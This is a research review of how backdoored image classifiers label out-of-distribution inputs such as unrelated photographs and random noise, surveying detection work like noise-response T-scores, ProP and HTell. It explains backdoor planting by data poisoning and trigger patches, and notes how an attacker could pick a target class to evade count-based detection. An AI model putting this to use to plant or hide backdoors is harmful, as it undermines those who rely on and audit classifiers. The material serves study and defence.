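# How backdoored image classifiers respond to out-of-distribution inputs

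## Backdoors, target classes and out-of-distribution inputs

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier is about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary inputs, but an attacker has made it assign certain inputs to a chosen class, called the target class. These inputs may carry a small added pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign, or they may be natural pictures of a kind unrelated to the classifier's task.

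A road-sign classifier will return a road sign even for an image unrelated to its task, such as a photograph of a cow or a square of random noise. If the model has a backdoor, it might choose the target class for such images more often than it should, even though they contain no trigger. Counts of the predicted classes on unrelated photographs show that this happens in some models. If this bias were strong and consistent enough, it would help an inspector tell backdoored models from clean ones, and might even reveal the target class.

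### How a classifier labels an image that fits no class

For each of its $k$ classes, a neural network computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier's probabilities are all positive and add up to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. There is no entry for "none of these", so the classifier always predicts one of the listed classes, even if that class is only slightly more probable than the next.

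Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. An image that scores badly on every class can therefore get the same 94% as an image that scores very well on one of them, provided the differences are equal.

In-distribution inputs are the kind a classifier's builders meant it to handle. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of its classes. For example, an image of a cow is OOD for a road-sign classifier, but the softmax output has no option for "none of these classes".

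### Triggers and poisoned training data

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer tests the network on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough, so a dishonest firm has to keep accuracy high on images without the trigger. The customer also specifies the architecture, so the firm cannot add a separate trigger detector and has to encode the backdoor in the network's weights.

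They used data poisoning. They randomly picked a fraction of the training images in MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied each one, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, gave the copy the label they wanted, and added it to the training set. Then they trained the usual network on the mixture, sometimes adjusting settings such as the step size to make training converge.

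In their single-target attack, triggered images of one digit go to one other digit. They tried all 90 pairs. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honest network, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits missed the attacker's label. The attack success rate, which is the fraction of backdoor inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was thus at least 99.91%. Road signs were harder. With a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs came out as speed-limit signs. The team also stuck a real Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

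A more general design is the all-to-one attack, in which triggered images from every class go to the same target. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target. Gu and colleagues, for example, sent each triggered digit to the next digit up, with an average error of 0.56%. Every class is then a target, so it mainly makes sense to ask whether out-of-distribution inputs tend to be assigned to the target class when the backdoor has only one.

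*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), where the attacker edits the weights directly instead of poisoning the data, has a compact formula for a patch trigger. If $x$ is the image, $\Delta$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask of zeros and ones that marks where the pattern goes, the triggered image is

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

and the backdoored model should give $x'$ the label $y_t$, which the attacker has fixed in advance. Outside the mask the picture stays as it was.

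There is some reason to expect that a backdoor would not affect how a classifier treats an out-of-distribution input such as a picture of a cow. In a backdoored road-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active on signs with the trigger and inactive on clean signs, which looks like a separate trigger detector. But they compared only road signs, so the result doesn't show whether those neurons stay inactive on other images. The digit experiment has the same limit. The team checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in ordinary digits, so that no clean digit would set off the backdoor by accident. However, a photograph of a white wall has bright pixels in that corner, and so does much random noise. The poisoned training set doesn't determine what the network does with either, and neither the customer's accuracy test nor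 the attack success rate would reveal it.

### Semantic backdoors

A semantic backdoor needs no added pattern. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, define it through the training set. The attacker takes the clean data $D$ and adds a set $B$ of images from some source of his own choosing, all with the same label $t$:

$$D_p = D \cup B$$

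Suppose a classifier is meant to distinguish ten kinds of animal, and an attacker adds a few thousand photographs of lighthouses to the training data with the label "frog". The trained model's frog class then covers both frogs and lighthouses. Attackers have reason to choose images with little or no overlap with the real task, since overlap would reduce ordinary accuracy and might reveal the backdoor. Berta and colleagues assume that the model's creator plants such a backdoor deliberately, because it would be hard to get lighthouses into somebody else's frog data just by publishing them.

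The term has an older and looser use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, whom Berta and colleagues cite, had backdoors that respond to green cars or to cars with racing stripes. Those are odd members of a class that the model already has. The lighthouses belong to no class at all, so here the backdoor's own inputs are OOD, and anyone who wants to measure side effects has to set them apart. An ordinary OOD input, for this purpose, is one that carries no trigger, that nobody has optimised against the model, and that does not come from the backdoor's own class of images. For the frog model, lighthouses are out. Teapots, bridges and noise are in. (A bridge is arguably a borderline case, being closer to a lighthouse than a teapot is.)

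### Near, far, and the maximum softmax probability

OOD inputs differ in how far they lie from the training images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, images from CIFAR-100 are near-OOD, since they have the same format but show a hundred other categories. Random noise is far-OOD. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset fall in between, and researchers usually treat them as easier to detect than CIFAR-100 images.

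Spotting them is the business of OOD detection. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who also proposed the simplest method. It uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of whichever class wins:

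$$s(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

*Igeood* (2022) defines a detector that flags an input $x$ as OOD if its score $s(x)$ is at or below a chosen threshold $\delta$. Researchers use the AUROC to evaluate a score without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution image gets a higher score than a random OOD one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

One might hope for a flat output on an image that fits nowhere, with about 10% for each of ten classes. That seldom happens. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the exponential in the softmax turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. Some of their results, all in percent:

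| Training images | OOD inputs | Mean MSP on the OOD inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91 | 90 |
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 83 | 99 |
| MNIST digits | Printed characters (notMNIST) | 92 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77 | 88 |

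A digit classifier's predictions on pure noise had an average confidence of 91%. MSP still separated the noise from the digits fairly well, because real digits tend to receive even higher confidence.

An input's distance from the training data is also a poor guide to the model's confidence. The CIFAR-100 model was more confident about noise than about photographs of scenes, though noise is surely less like its training images. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) reports a similar result. With a standard classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MSP did slightly better on house numbers than on CIFAR-100 (91.8% against 87.9%), as one would expect. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, MSP did worse on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 (71.4% against 75.4%). Noise and photographs therefore need separate tests, because a result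 on one may not hold for the other.

### Which class, and how confidently

MSP measures how large the winning probability is and ignores which class won. That omission matters a great deal for backdoors. Consider a ten-class model and two OOD images, with made-up logits:

| | Frog logit | Each of the other nine logits | Probability of frog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.2 | 0 | 11.9% | 9.8% |
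| Image B | 5 | 0 | 94.3% | 0.6% |

Both images get the label "frog", so they count equally in a tally of the labels assigned to OOD images. An MSP detector with a threshold of 50% would flag A but not B.

Two hypothetical models each classify a hundred OOD images. The first gives every image the same output as image A, so frog's OOD share, the fraction of the OOD images assigned to that class, is 100%, and the mean MSP is 12%. The second assigns ten images to each class with 94% confidence every time, so frog's share is 10% and the mean MSP is 94%. A detector that used only confidence would not flag the first model, even though that model assigns every image to frog.

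In the first model, the frog logit leads by only 0.2, which is enough to decide the predicted class. On a real photograph of a horse, the horse logit may be several points above the rest, so an extra 0.2 for frog would not change the prediction. Ordinary accuracy could therefore stay the same while every flat OOD input moved to one class. Experiments are needed to show whether backdoors produce such a lead, and whether it is small or large. Neither question can be answered from confidence alone. Reporting only counts is also insufficient, because image A and image B would be counted the same way.

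### Do triggered images look out-of-distribution?

Some researchers have tested whether an image from the classifier's own task looks OOD to detectors once it carries a trigger. Two tests suggest that it does so weakly, and that much depends on the attack. *PatchBackdoor* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and puts the backdoor into a specially optimised patch that stays in the camera's view. MSP distinguished CIFAR-10 images with the patch from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 68.3%, compared with 79.8% for CIFAR-100 and 89.9% for house numbers. Three other detectors scored between 68.1% and 78.3% on the patch. But the model was clean, and the patch is in every picture whether or not the trigger object is present, so these figures measure how unusual the altered picture looks, not how a poisoned network responds. Mirzaei and Mathis came closer to the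 usual case by treating clean images as in-distribution and triggered ones as OOD. On CIFAR-10 their detector, AROS, scored 80.3 against BadNets triggers, 62.7 against WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and 57.2 against SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. They do not name the metric for this test, but if it is AUROC, their main metric, 57.2 is not far above chance. STRIP, which is designed to detect triggered inputs by checking how stable the prediction is when the image changes, scored 79.2, 39.5 and 36.4. Mirzaei and Mathis's explanation is that a trigger changes pixels but not the subject of the picture, whereas OOD detection normally relies on a difference in subject.

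Unlike a triggered stop sign, the cow is an unfamiliar subject with no trigger, so a detector's score on triggered stop signs doesn't show which label the cow gets. Testing whether a model favors the target class on such inputs requires counting how many receive the target label and comparing that count with a baseline. There is no reason to expect a clean model to spread OOD inputs evenly across classes, so 10% is not a reliable baseline for a ten-class model. Berta and colleagues note that some natural OOD inputs act as "unintended" semantic backdoors, with no attacker involved. A model that labels 40% of teapots as frogs is therefore suspicious only if a clean model, trained in the same way and shown the same teapots, labels considerably fewer of them as frogs.

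## Counts on unrelated natural images

Berta and colleagues trained clean and backdoored classifiers the same way, ran a large set of unrelated photographs through all of them, and counted how many went to each class. Many of the backdoored models tended to put unfamiliar photographs in the target class, including kinds that had no part in the backdoor. This is probably the most direct evidence on the subject, though it takes up only a short passage and two charts in a paper mainly about a detector for semantic backdoors.

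### The models

The two tasks were CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with ten classes each. Imagenette consists of easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For each task, the team trained 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones, which together they call a pool. All the models used ResNet-18, a common architecture of moderate size. The clean models in a pool differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images.

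To make a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, the team picked a target class at random and added all the images from one CIFAR-100 superclass, a group of five of that dataset's hundred categories. In one model the target was "horse" and the superclass was fruit and vegetables, so the network learned to label both horses and apples as "horse". A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images and a CIFAR-100 superclass has 2,500, so backdoor images made up about a third of the enlarged class. The extra size may itself contribute to the pull toward the target class. For Imagenette, the team added one random ImageNet class from outside the task.

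The choice of backdoor images was only partly random. The team first ruled out the OOD class that most strongly activated the target class in a clean model, since an attacker gains little by planting a backdoor that clean models already have. For a target such as "truck", the excluded class would presumably be one of CIFAR-100's two vehicle superclasses.

Each task had three pools of models, one trained normally and two trained adversarially. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly to make the model's error as large as possible, then trains the model on the altered image. Each pixel value could change by up to 4/255 of its full range in one adversarial pool and up to 8/255 in the other. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models also received a million synthetic images from a generative model, and synthetic images made up 70% of every training batch. The adversarially trained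 CIFAR-100 models received another million synthetic images. The adversarial pools therefore differ from the normal one in more than robustness, so clean and backdoored models can be compared fairly only within the same pool.

With normal training, average accuracy was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on Imagenette, and the attack success rate was 90% on both. The backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary images. The clean models assigned the same backdoor images to the intended target class only at chance level, about one time in ten.

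That chance-level result is compatible with clean models spreading unfamiliar images very unevenly over the classes. A model's shares for the ten classes always add up to 100%, so the share of a randomly chosen class averages 10% however uneven the spread is. Even if a clean model labeled every lighthouse "ship", the average over random targets would still be 10%.

### What the models did with other OOD images

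Next, Berta and colleagues tested the models on OOD images that were not backdoors. They present the results in two grids, one each for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Each row is a model, each column is a class, and each cell counts the OOD images for which that class had the highest output. The rows for clean models cover the whole OOD dataset, while the row for a backdoored model leaves out images of its backdoor class. For example, the row for the horse model would include flowers, fish and buses, but no fruit or vegetables.

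A single clean model assigns many OOD images to some classes and few to others. The team calls the first kind "generic" classes and the second "specific" classes.

In the backdoored rows, the target class acts "almost like an OOD-detector class in many cases". An OOD-detector class is an extra class that engineers add to a classifier and train on assorted outliers, so that the classifier can assign unfamiliar images to it. The attacker here added only one kind of outlier to the horse class, but the backdoored classifiers assigned other outliers to that class too.

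The strength of the effect is unclear because the description of the result gives neither an average share for the target classes nor the number of backdoored models that showed the pull. "In many cases" could mean eight out of fourteen models or thirteen out of fourteen. The description also doesn't separate normal from adversarial training, so we can't tell whether robustness strengthens or weakens the pull.

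The rows of such a grid also have different totals. CIFAR-100's test set has 10,000 images, 500 per superclass, so a clean row would add up to 10,000 and a backdoored row to 9,500. Shares are therefore safer to compare than raw counts. Even the shares are slightly biased, because the superclass left out of a backdoored row is never the one whose images would most often be assigned to the target class without a backdoor. If a model with no backdoor effect assigns 1,000 of the 10,000 images to "horse", and none of those are among the 500 left out, its share for "horse" rises from 10% to about 10.5% because the total is smaller. This increase is far too small to make a class look like an OOD detector, and an inspector can remove the bias by giving the clean models the same 9,500 images.

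### Uneven shares in ordinary classifiers

Other researchers have found the same unevenness in classifiers that had nothing to do with backdoors. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, ran OOD images through ordinarily trained models and counted the number $N_i$ that each class $i$ received. Dividing by the total gives the class's OOD share:

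$$P(y = i \mid o) = \frac{N_i}{N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_K}$$

Here $o$ stands for "out-of-distribution" (OOD) and $K$ is the number of classes. The paper reports that, in several tasks, models assign OOD inputs unevenly across classes. One task was driving, where the model labels every pixel of a street scene with one of 19 classes. Its authors pasted cut-out objects from another dataset into 10,000 scenes and counted the labels the model gave to the pasted pixels. Some classes received far more than others. They also worked with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, using a large collection of tiny web images as the OOD set.

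To improve OOD detection, they penalised OOD images more heavily during training when those images fell into classes with large shares, and detection improved. This is some evidence that the imbalance is real enough to be useful, but little evidence of how large it is in image classifiers. An exponent in their method controls how closely the penalty follows the measured shares. They set it to 3 for driving, 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.025 for CIFAR-100. At 0.25, a class with sixteen times the share of another counts as only twice as large, and at 0.025 the two count almost equally.

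*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports a more extreme case, in which a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 received unaltered MNIST digits as OOD inputs. The model rarely predicted one of its classes, while it predicted another with an average confidence of 0.62. The paper studies attackers who want an OOD image to get a particular label, and concludes that attackers who cannot modify the images may be unable to obtain some labels.

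A model's shares depend on the OOD images as well as on the model. Handwritten digits look much alike, so a model may well assign most of them to the same class. CIFAR-100 is more varied, but only two of its twenty superclasses are vehicles, compared with four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its many animals will tend to go to the animal classes, and a vehicle class may look "specific" simply because the test set contains few vehicles. Class size can't explain the unevenness in a clean CIFAR-10 model, because all ten classes have the same number of training images. An inspector who tests a suspect model on CIFAR-100 therefore also needs clean models' shares on CIFAR-100 for comparison.

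### Comparing class by class

The following numbers are invented. An inspector gives the same 9,500 OOD images to 14 clean CIFAR-10 models and one suspect model, trained in the same way. An even split would be 950 images per class.

| Class | Clean models, average | Clean models, range | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2,185 (23%) | 1,900 to 2,470 | 2,280 (24%) |
| Frog | 950 (10%) | 570 to 1,330 | 1,235 (13%) |
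| Truck | 285 (3%) | 190 to 380 | 1,425 (15%) |
| Other seven together | 6,080 (64%) | – | 4,560 (48%) |

The suspect model's count for "truck" is five times the clean average and nearly four times the highest clean count. Its count for "bird" is larger, at 2.4 times the even split of 950, but clean models assign about that many images to "bird" too. An inspector who looked only for the largest count, or compared each class with the even split, would therefore suspect "bird" instead of "truck". A share of 15% is alarming for "truck", but it would be just above the clean range for "frog" and unusually low for "bird".

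The same table suggests that a backdoor would be hardest to see in a class that already attracts many OOD images. Suppose the backdoor draws an extra 200 OOD images into its target class. That moves "truck" from its average of 285 to 485, which no clean model reaches, but it moves "bird" from 2,185 to 2,385, which is still in the normal range. An attacker who expected this test would therefore choose a class like "bird". The attacker might also put a backdoor in every class, so that the ten effects compete and perhaps partly cancel. Berta and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with all ten classes poisoned, and with normal training these averaged 93% accuracy and an attack success rate of 86%, but the paper doesn't report which classes their other OOD images went to.

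The comparison works well in this example because "truck" attracts few images in all fourteen clean models. If it attracted 2% of the images with one random seed and 18% with another, the suspect model's 15% would not be evidence of a backdoor. The published description reports that classes differ within a clean model, but not whether the same classes are generic across clean models, which the comparison depends on.

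### How far the finding reaches

With fourteen backdoored models and ten possible targets, each class is the target of only 1.4 models on average. If targets are chosen at random, any given class has a 23% chance of never being the target in a pool. Conclusions about a particular class would therefore rest on one or two backdoored models.

The pool as a whole could still show clearly whether backdoors affect other OOD images. If a backdoor has no effect on them, the target class's share should come from the same distribution as the 14 clean models' shares for that class, so it has a one in fifteen chance of being the highest. Among fourteen backdoored models, about one would have the highest share for its target class by chance, and seven would be hard to explain that way. Reporting how many do would replace "in many cases" with a rate that other groups could try to reproduce.

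The grids also don't show how confident the models were. The counts would be the same even if the target class had only a tiny lead, whereas the phrase "OOD-detector class" suggests a large one, as if the network had learned something like "unfamiliar".

The test images raise a further doubt because they came from the same dataset as the backdoor images. If the horse model labels flowers and trees "horse", it may just be generalising from fruit and vegetables, which look rather similar. That explanation would be less plausible for telephones and fish. A breakdown by superclass would separate these cases, but the grids give only a total for each output class. However, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of small web images, and the Imagenette classes and their backdoors all come from ImageNet. The networks are therefore unlikely to have recognised the backdoor images by some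 quirk of file compression or image size and then applied the target label to everything with the same quirk.

All these backdoors are semantic. The attacker trains the target class on whole pictures of unfamiliar things, so the classifier could plausibly assign other unfamiliar things to that class too. With a BadNets-type trigger backdoor, every training image has a familiar subject, so counts from semantic backdoors are weak evidence that unfamiliar images would be assigned to the target class in the same way.

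No other group seems to have published the same count for backdoored models. The closest second set of models comes from Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Their "latent-class attack" is a semantic backdoor. They removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, relabelled all of that class's training images as one of the other nine classes, and trained a nine-class model. For example, a model could learn to label airplanes as frogs. They did this for every ordered pair of classes, which gave 90 backdoored models, and repeated it with a ten-class subset of TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. They also trained ten clean models for each dataset, each with one class left out entirely.

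| | Clean models, accuracy | Backdoored models, accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| TinyImageNet subset | 74.0% | 72.6% | 77.2% |

Yang and colleagues, using a different source of backdoor images, also got a class to absorb a foreign category with almost no loss of accuracy. But they measured only whether new images of the hidden class reached the target. They did not count other OOD images, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that the target class attracts those too. Their 180 backdoored models could be used to test it by running CIFAR-100 images through them and counting how many are assigned to the target class. In the CIFAR-10 set, each class is the target nine times, each time with a different hidden class, which is far better coverage than 1.4 models per class. The test would also help with the problem of the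 shared source, because the test images would come from a different dataset than the hidden classes.

Berta and colleagues also trained pools of models with three other architectures and on two other datasets, one of dog breeds and one of faces, with attack success rates between 78% and 96%, but they describe OOD counts only for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Counts for the face models would be especially interesting. Those models recognise 100 people, and in each backdoored one the target person's class also contains photographs of somebody else. If the backdoored face models also favour the target class on OOD inputs, they would tend to identify strangers in general as the target person, and a door controlled by one would open for many more people than the attacker intended.

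## Tests with random noise

The counts on photographs came from tests of semantic backdoors. Much of the evidence on trigger backdoors comes from random noise, which a tester can generate in any amount without a dataset.

In *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) fed noise of varying strength to clean and backdoored classifiers. Most of the backdoored classifiers classified strong noise with very high confidence, while the clean ones did not. They also claim that backdoored models assign the noise to the target class, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

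### The T-score

The test starts with an image $x$. For each colour value of each pixel, the tester draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies it by a noise strength $\sigma$, and adds the result to the pixel. The tester then runs the noisy image through the classifier and checks whether the maximum softmax probability exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, such as 0.95. The T-score is the fraction of noisy images that pass:

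$$T_\sigma^\gamma = \frac{|\{x : \max_i \, p_i(x + \sigma\eta) > \gamma\}|}{|\{x\}|}$$

Here $\eta$ is the random numbers. Repeating the test with increasing $\sigma$ gives a curve of T-score against noise strength. Erichson and colleagues call it a titration curve, after the chemical procedure of slowly adding one solution to another until they react.

Pure noise gave nearly the same scores as noise added to images, probably because the added noise was so strong. For one CIFAR-10 network the noise had $\sigma = 10$, while a trigger of intensity 1 adds only 1 to a pixel's value, so hardly anything of the original photograph can have remained.

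As $\sigma$ increased, the curves of the backdoored models generally rose sharply, while those of the clean models rose slowly. The T-scores below are for pure noise and a threshold of 0.95. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch near the bottom right corner. The backdoored models differed in target class and trigger intensity.

| Network and training images | Noise strength $\sigma$ | Clean model | Backdoored models |
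|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9% to 96.6% (five models) |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6% to 99.9% (five models) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0% to 99.9% (five models) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8% and 99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6%, 99.9% and 99.9% |

(One of the WideResNet results for CIFAR-10 must contain a misprint, since it has more outputs above 0.99 than above 0.95.)

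Raising the threshold to 0.99 made the backdoored ResNets easier to distinguish from the clean one. The clean model's score fell from 18.9% to 0.6%, while every backdoored model stayed at 89.0% or higher. LeNet, a small, old network, was harder to judge, as was the PyramidNet with target class 3. That PyramidNet's trigger worked on 99.8% of images, but its score was less than half those of the PyramidNets with targets 28 and 53. With only one model per target, it is impossible to tell whether class 3 or an unlucky random seed caused the low score.

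The team also tried a watermark spread over the picture as the trigger. All 15 watermark models scored 100%, even the five ResNets in which the trigger worked on only 82% to 85% of images.

In another experiment, they varied the intensity of the patch and kept the number of poisoned images fixed. A very faint patch produced no working backdoor, and the T-score stayed low. At a certain intensity, the attack success rate and the T-score both jumped. This suggests that the score responds to the backdoor itself, not just to mislabelled images in the training set. Once the trigger works, however, the T-score can change considerably while the attack success rate barely changes. For LeNets with the same target class, intensities of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave T-scores of 65.9%, 96.6% and 72.5%, while the attack success rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.9%.

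### Five clean models

The patch and watermark tests used the same clean models, so the study compared 35 backdoored models with only five clean ones, one for each row of the table. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but five clean models are too few to show reliably how often the test would raise a false alarm. A test that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still flag none of the five about one time in twenty.

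Erichson and colleagues also chose $\sigma$ after looking at the curves, picking for each network a noise strength at which the clean and backdoored models were far apart. Their choices ranged from 4 to 100. An inspector with a single suspect model would need clean models of the same kind to choose $\sigma$. Even then, a second clean ResNet might score 5% or 60% at $\sigma = 10$, and the published results give no basis for predicting which.

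A clean model whose training stopped too soon could look somewhat like a backdoored one. The team plotted curves for a clean ResNet at several stages of training, and early in training its T-score also rose as the noise got stronger. Hendrycks and Gimpel's clean digit classifier was also very confident about Gaussian noise, though they used a different network and presumably a different noise strength.

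The triggers were also simple, each a fixed, visible pattern with one target class. That was a reasonable choice in 2020, but it leaves out attacks that warp the image slightly or use a different trigger for each image.

### Which class gets the noise

The T-score, like the maximum softmax probability, does not depend on which class the model predicts. But Erichson and colleagues also say that the target class acts as a "sink" for noisy images. They support this with a small four-class demonstration, in which they put the patch on 10% of the training images and made class 0 the target. They then took one image from each of the other three classes, raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 10, and averaged the four logits over 200 draws of the noise at each step. The averages hardly moved in the clean model but drifted toward the region of class 0 in the backdoored model. For the larger networks, the paper's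 tables give T-scores but not counts of the predicted classes, so they don't show whether those networks' confident predictions went to the target.

A short calculation in the paper narrows down when a sink can appear. For weak noise, the logit $Z_k$ of class $k$ changes almost linearly:

$$Z_k(x + \sigma\eta) \approx Z_k(x) + \sigma \sum_j \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_j}\,\eta_j$$

The index $j$ runs over all the colour values in the image. Each $\eta_j$ is positive as often as negative, so the average change is zero for every class, including the target. A steady drift toward one class therefore requires noise strong enough to make this approximation inaccurate, and shouldn't appear in slightly grainy photographs.

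The same gradients can help to locate the trigger. Erichson and colleagues computed them on noisy images and kept, for each pixel, the largest value over all classes and colours:

$$\bar g_{ij} = \max_{k,c} \frac{\partial Z_k(x + \sigma\eta)}{\partial x_{ijc}}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ is its colour channel. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with target class 3, the map was brightest in the lower right corner, where the trigger patch goes. Computing the map requires access to the model's weights, while the T-score can be computed from its outputs alone.

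### Sinks in clean models

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) trained a small, clean convolutional network on MNIST, where it reached 99.2% accuracy, and gave it a million images of white noise. The network labelled most of them "8". Borji and Lin suggest this is because an 8 shares much of its structure with the other digits.

They also tested seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers, each with a thousand classes. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each assigned all one million noise images to a single class, while ResNet-152 used 436 classes. The noise was less random than in the MNIST test because the images were sums of wave patterns with weights derived from CIFAR-10 photographs. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, while the networks had trained on images 224 pixels wide. This mismatch may have concentrated the predictions in fewer classes.

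A clean model can therefore have a sink as extreme as any reported for a backdoored one. Borji and Lin's counts don't show how confident the predictions were, so they are compatible with a narrower claim by Erichson and colleagues, who observed high-confidence sinks only in backdoored models. As with photographs, an inspector still needs counts from similar clean models for comparison, and a backdoor in a digit classifier would be hardest to detect if its target were "8".

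Noise can reveal a trigger even when the counts look normal. Borji and Lin put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of half the zeros in MNIST and relabelled those images "1". After training, they fed the model noise and averaged the noise images it assigned to each class. The patch showed up in the averages. Some noise images happen to have bright pixels in roughly the shape of the x. The model presumably labels these "1" slightly more often than other noise images, so those pixels stand out in the average of enough images. The same method worked for a c-shaped patch that made the model classify eights as nines and for an H-shaped patch that made a CIFAR-10 model classify birds as cats.

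The drawback is that the test needs millions of images, according to *Adversarial examples are useful too!* (Borji, 2020). A later version that optimises each noise image toward a class needs about 10,000.

### Noise at every layer

Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, did count predicted classes in backdoored models, but they put the noise inside the network. ProP, short for "propagation perturbation", feeds a random input to the model and adds Gaussian noise to the output of the activation function at each layer:

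$$a^{(l)} = \phi(z^{(l)}) + \text{noise}$$

In this formula, $z^{(l)}$ is the weighted sum that layer $l$ computes and $\phi$ is the activation function. The noise has a variance of 10,000, which is a standard deviation of 100. ProP runs the test many times and calculates how often the model predicts each class. Backdoored models predicted the target class in nearly 100% of runs, while clean models' predictions were spread more widely across the classes.

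Ren and Li summarise the shares in a "benign score":

$$\beta_s = (1 - p_{\max}) \times \frac{s_{\text{rest}}}{s_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the largest share, $s_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of all the shares, and $s_{\text{rest}}$ is the standard deviation without the largest. A score near zero suggests a backdoor. They tested five attacks, including BadNets, on three datasets and averaged the score over ten models for each combination of attack and dataset.

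| Training images | Clean models, average score | Backdoored models, average score by attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.576 | 0.000 to 0.005 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.305 | 0.000 to 0.099 |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 0.483 | 0.004 to 0.024 |

Ren and Li report that ProP detected 100% of the backdoored models. However, they set the threshold empirically and give no count of false alarms, and an average of 0.305 could include some clean models with scores near zero. The formula can also give a fairly even split the same score as a model that puts everything in one class. If one of ten classes gets 19% of the runs and the other nine get 9% each, $s_{\text{rest}}$ is zero, so the score is zero.

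ProP distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones less clearly when the networks were small. With BadNets backdoors on road signs, the average score was 0.003 for the deepest of four networks and 0.253 for the shallowest, which is about halfway to the clean average. Ren and Li conclude that the score is reliable only when the network is large enough.

A more basic problem is that these shares do not describe how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs. Ren and Li observe that the distribution of predicted classes is the same whatever the input. A stop sign, a cow and a square of static all give the same result once the noise overwhelms them. The intact model must respond to its input, or it could not tell road signs apart. ProP therefore measures something about the network's weights. A model that predicts "frog" on every noisy run might still give cows and teapots a wide range of labels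 when no noise is added to its layers.

### Noise in the last layer

A much larger study from 2026 also bypasses the image. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, treat a classifier as two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the head turns the features into logits. In the simplest case the head is a single layer, and the logit of class $i$ is

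$$z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i$$

where $h$ is the list of features and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of the class. Their detector, HTell, skips the backbone and feeds random numbers to the head in place of $h$. It then averages each class's probability over all the random inputs. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the target.

This study has a clean baseline, which the earlier ones lacked. Yu and colleagues set the thresholds on one group of models and tested HTell on another group of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models. HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine of the clean ones (2.1%). Results were similar on the TinyImageNet part of the test (99.4% and 2.4%), which included a vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. On a smaller sample from the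 same collection, the detector DF-TND, which starts from random images and optimises them, found only 7% of the backdoored models.

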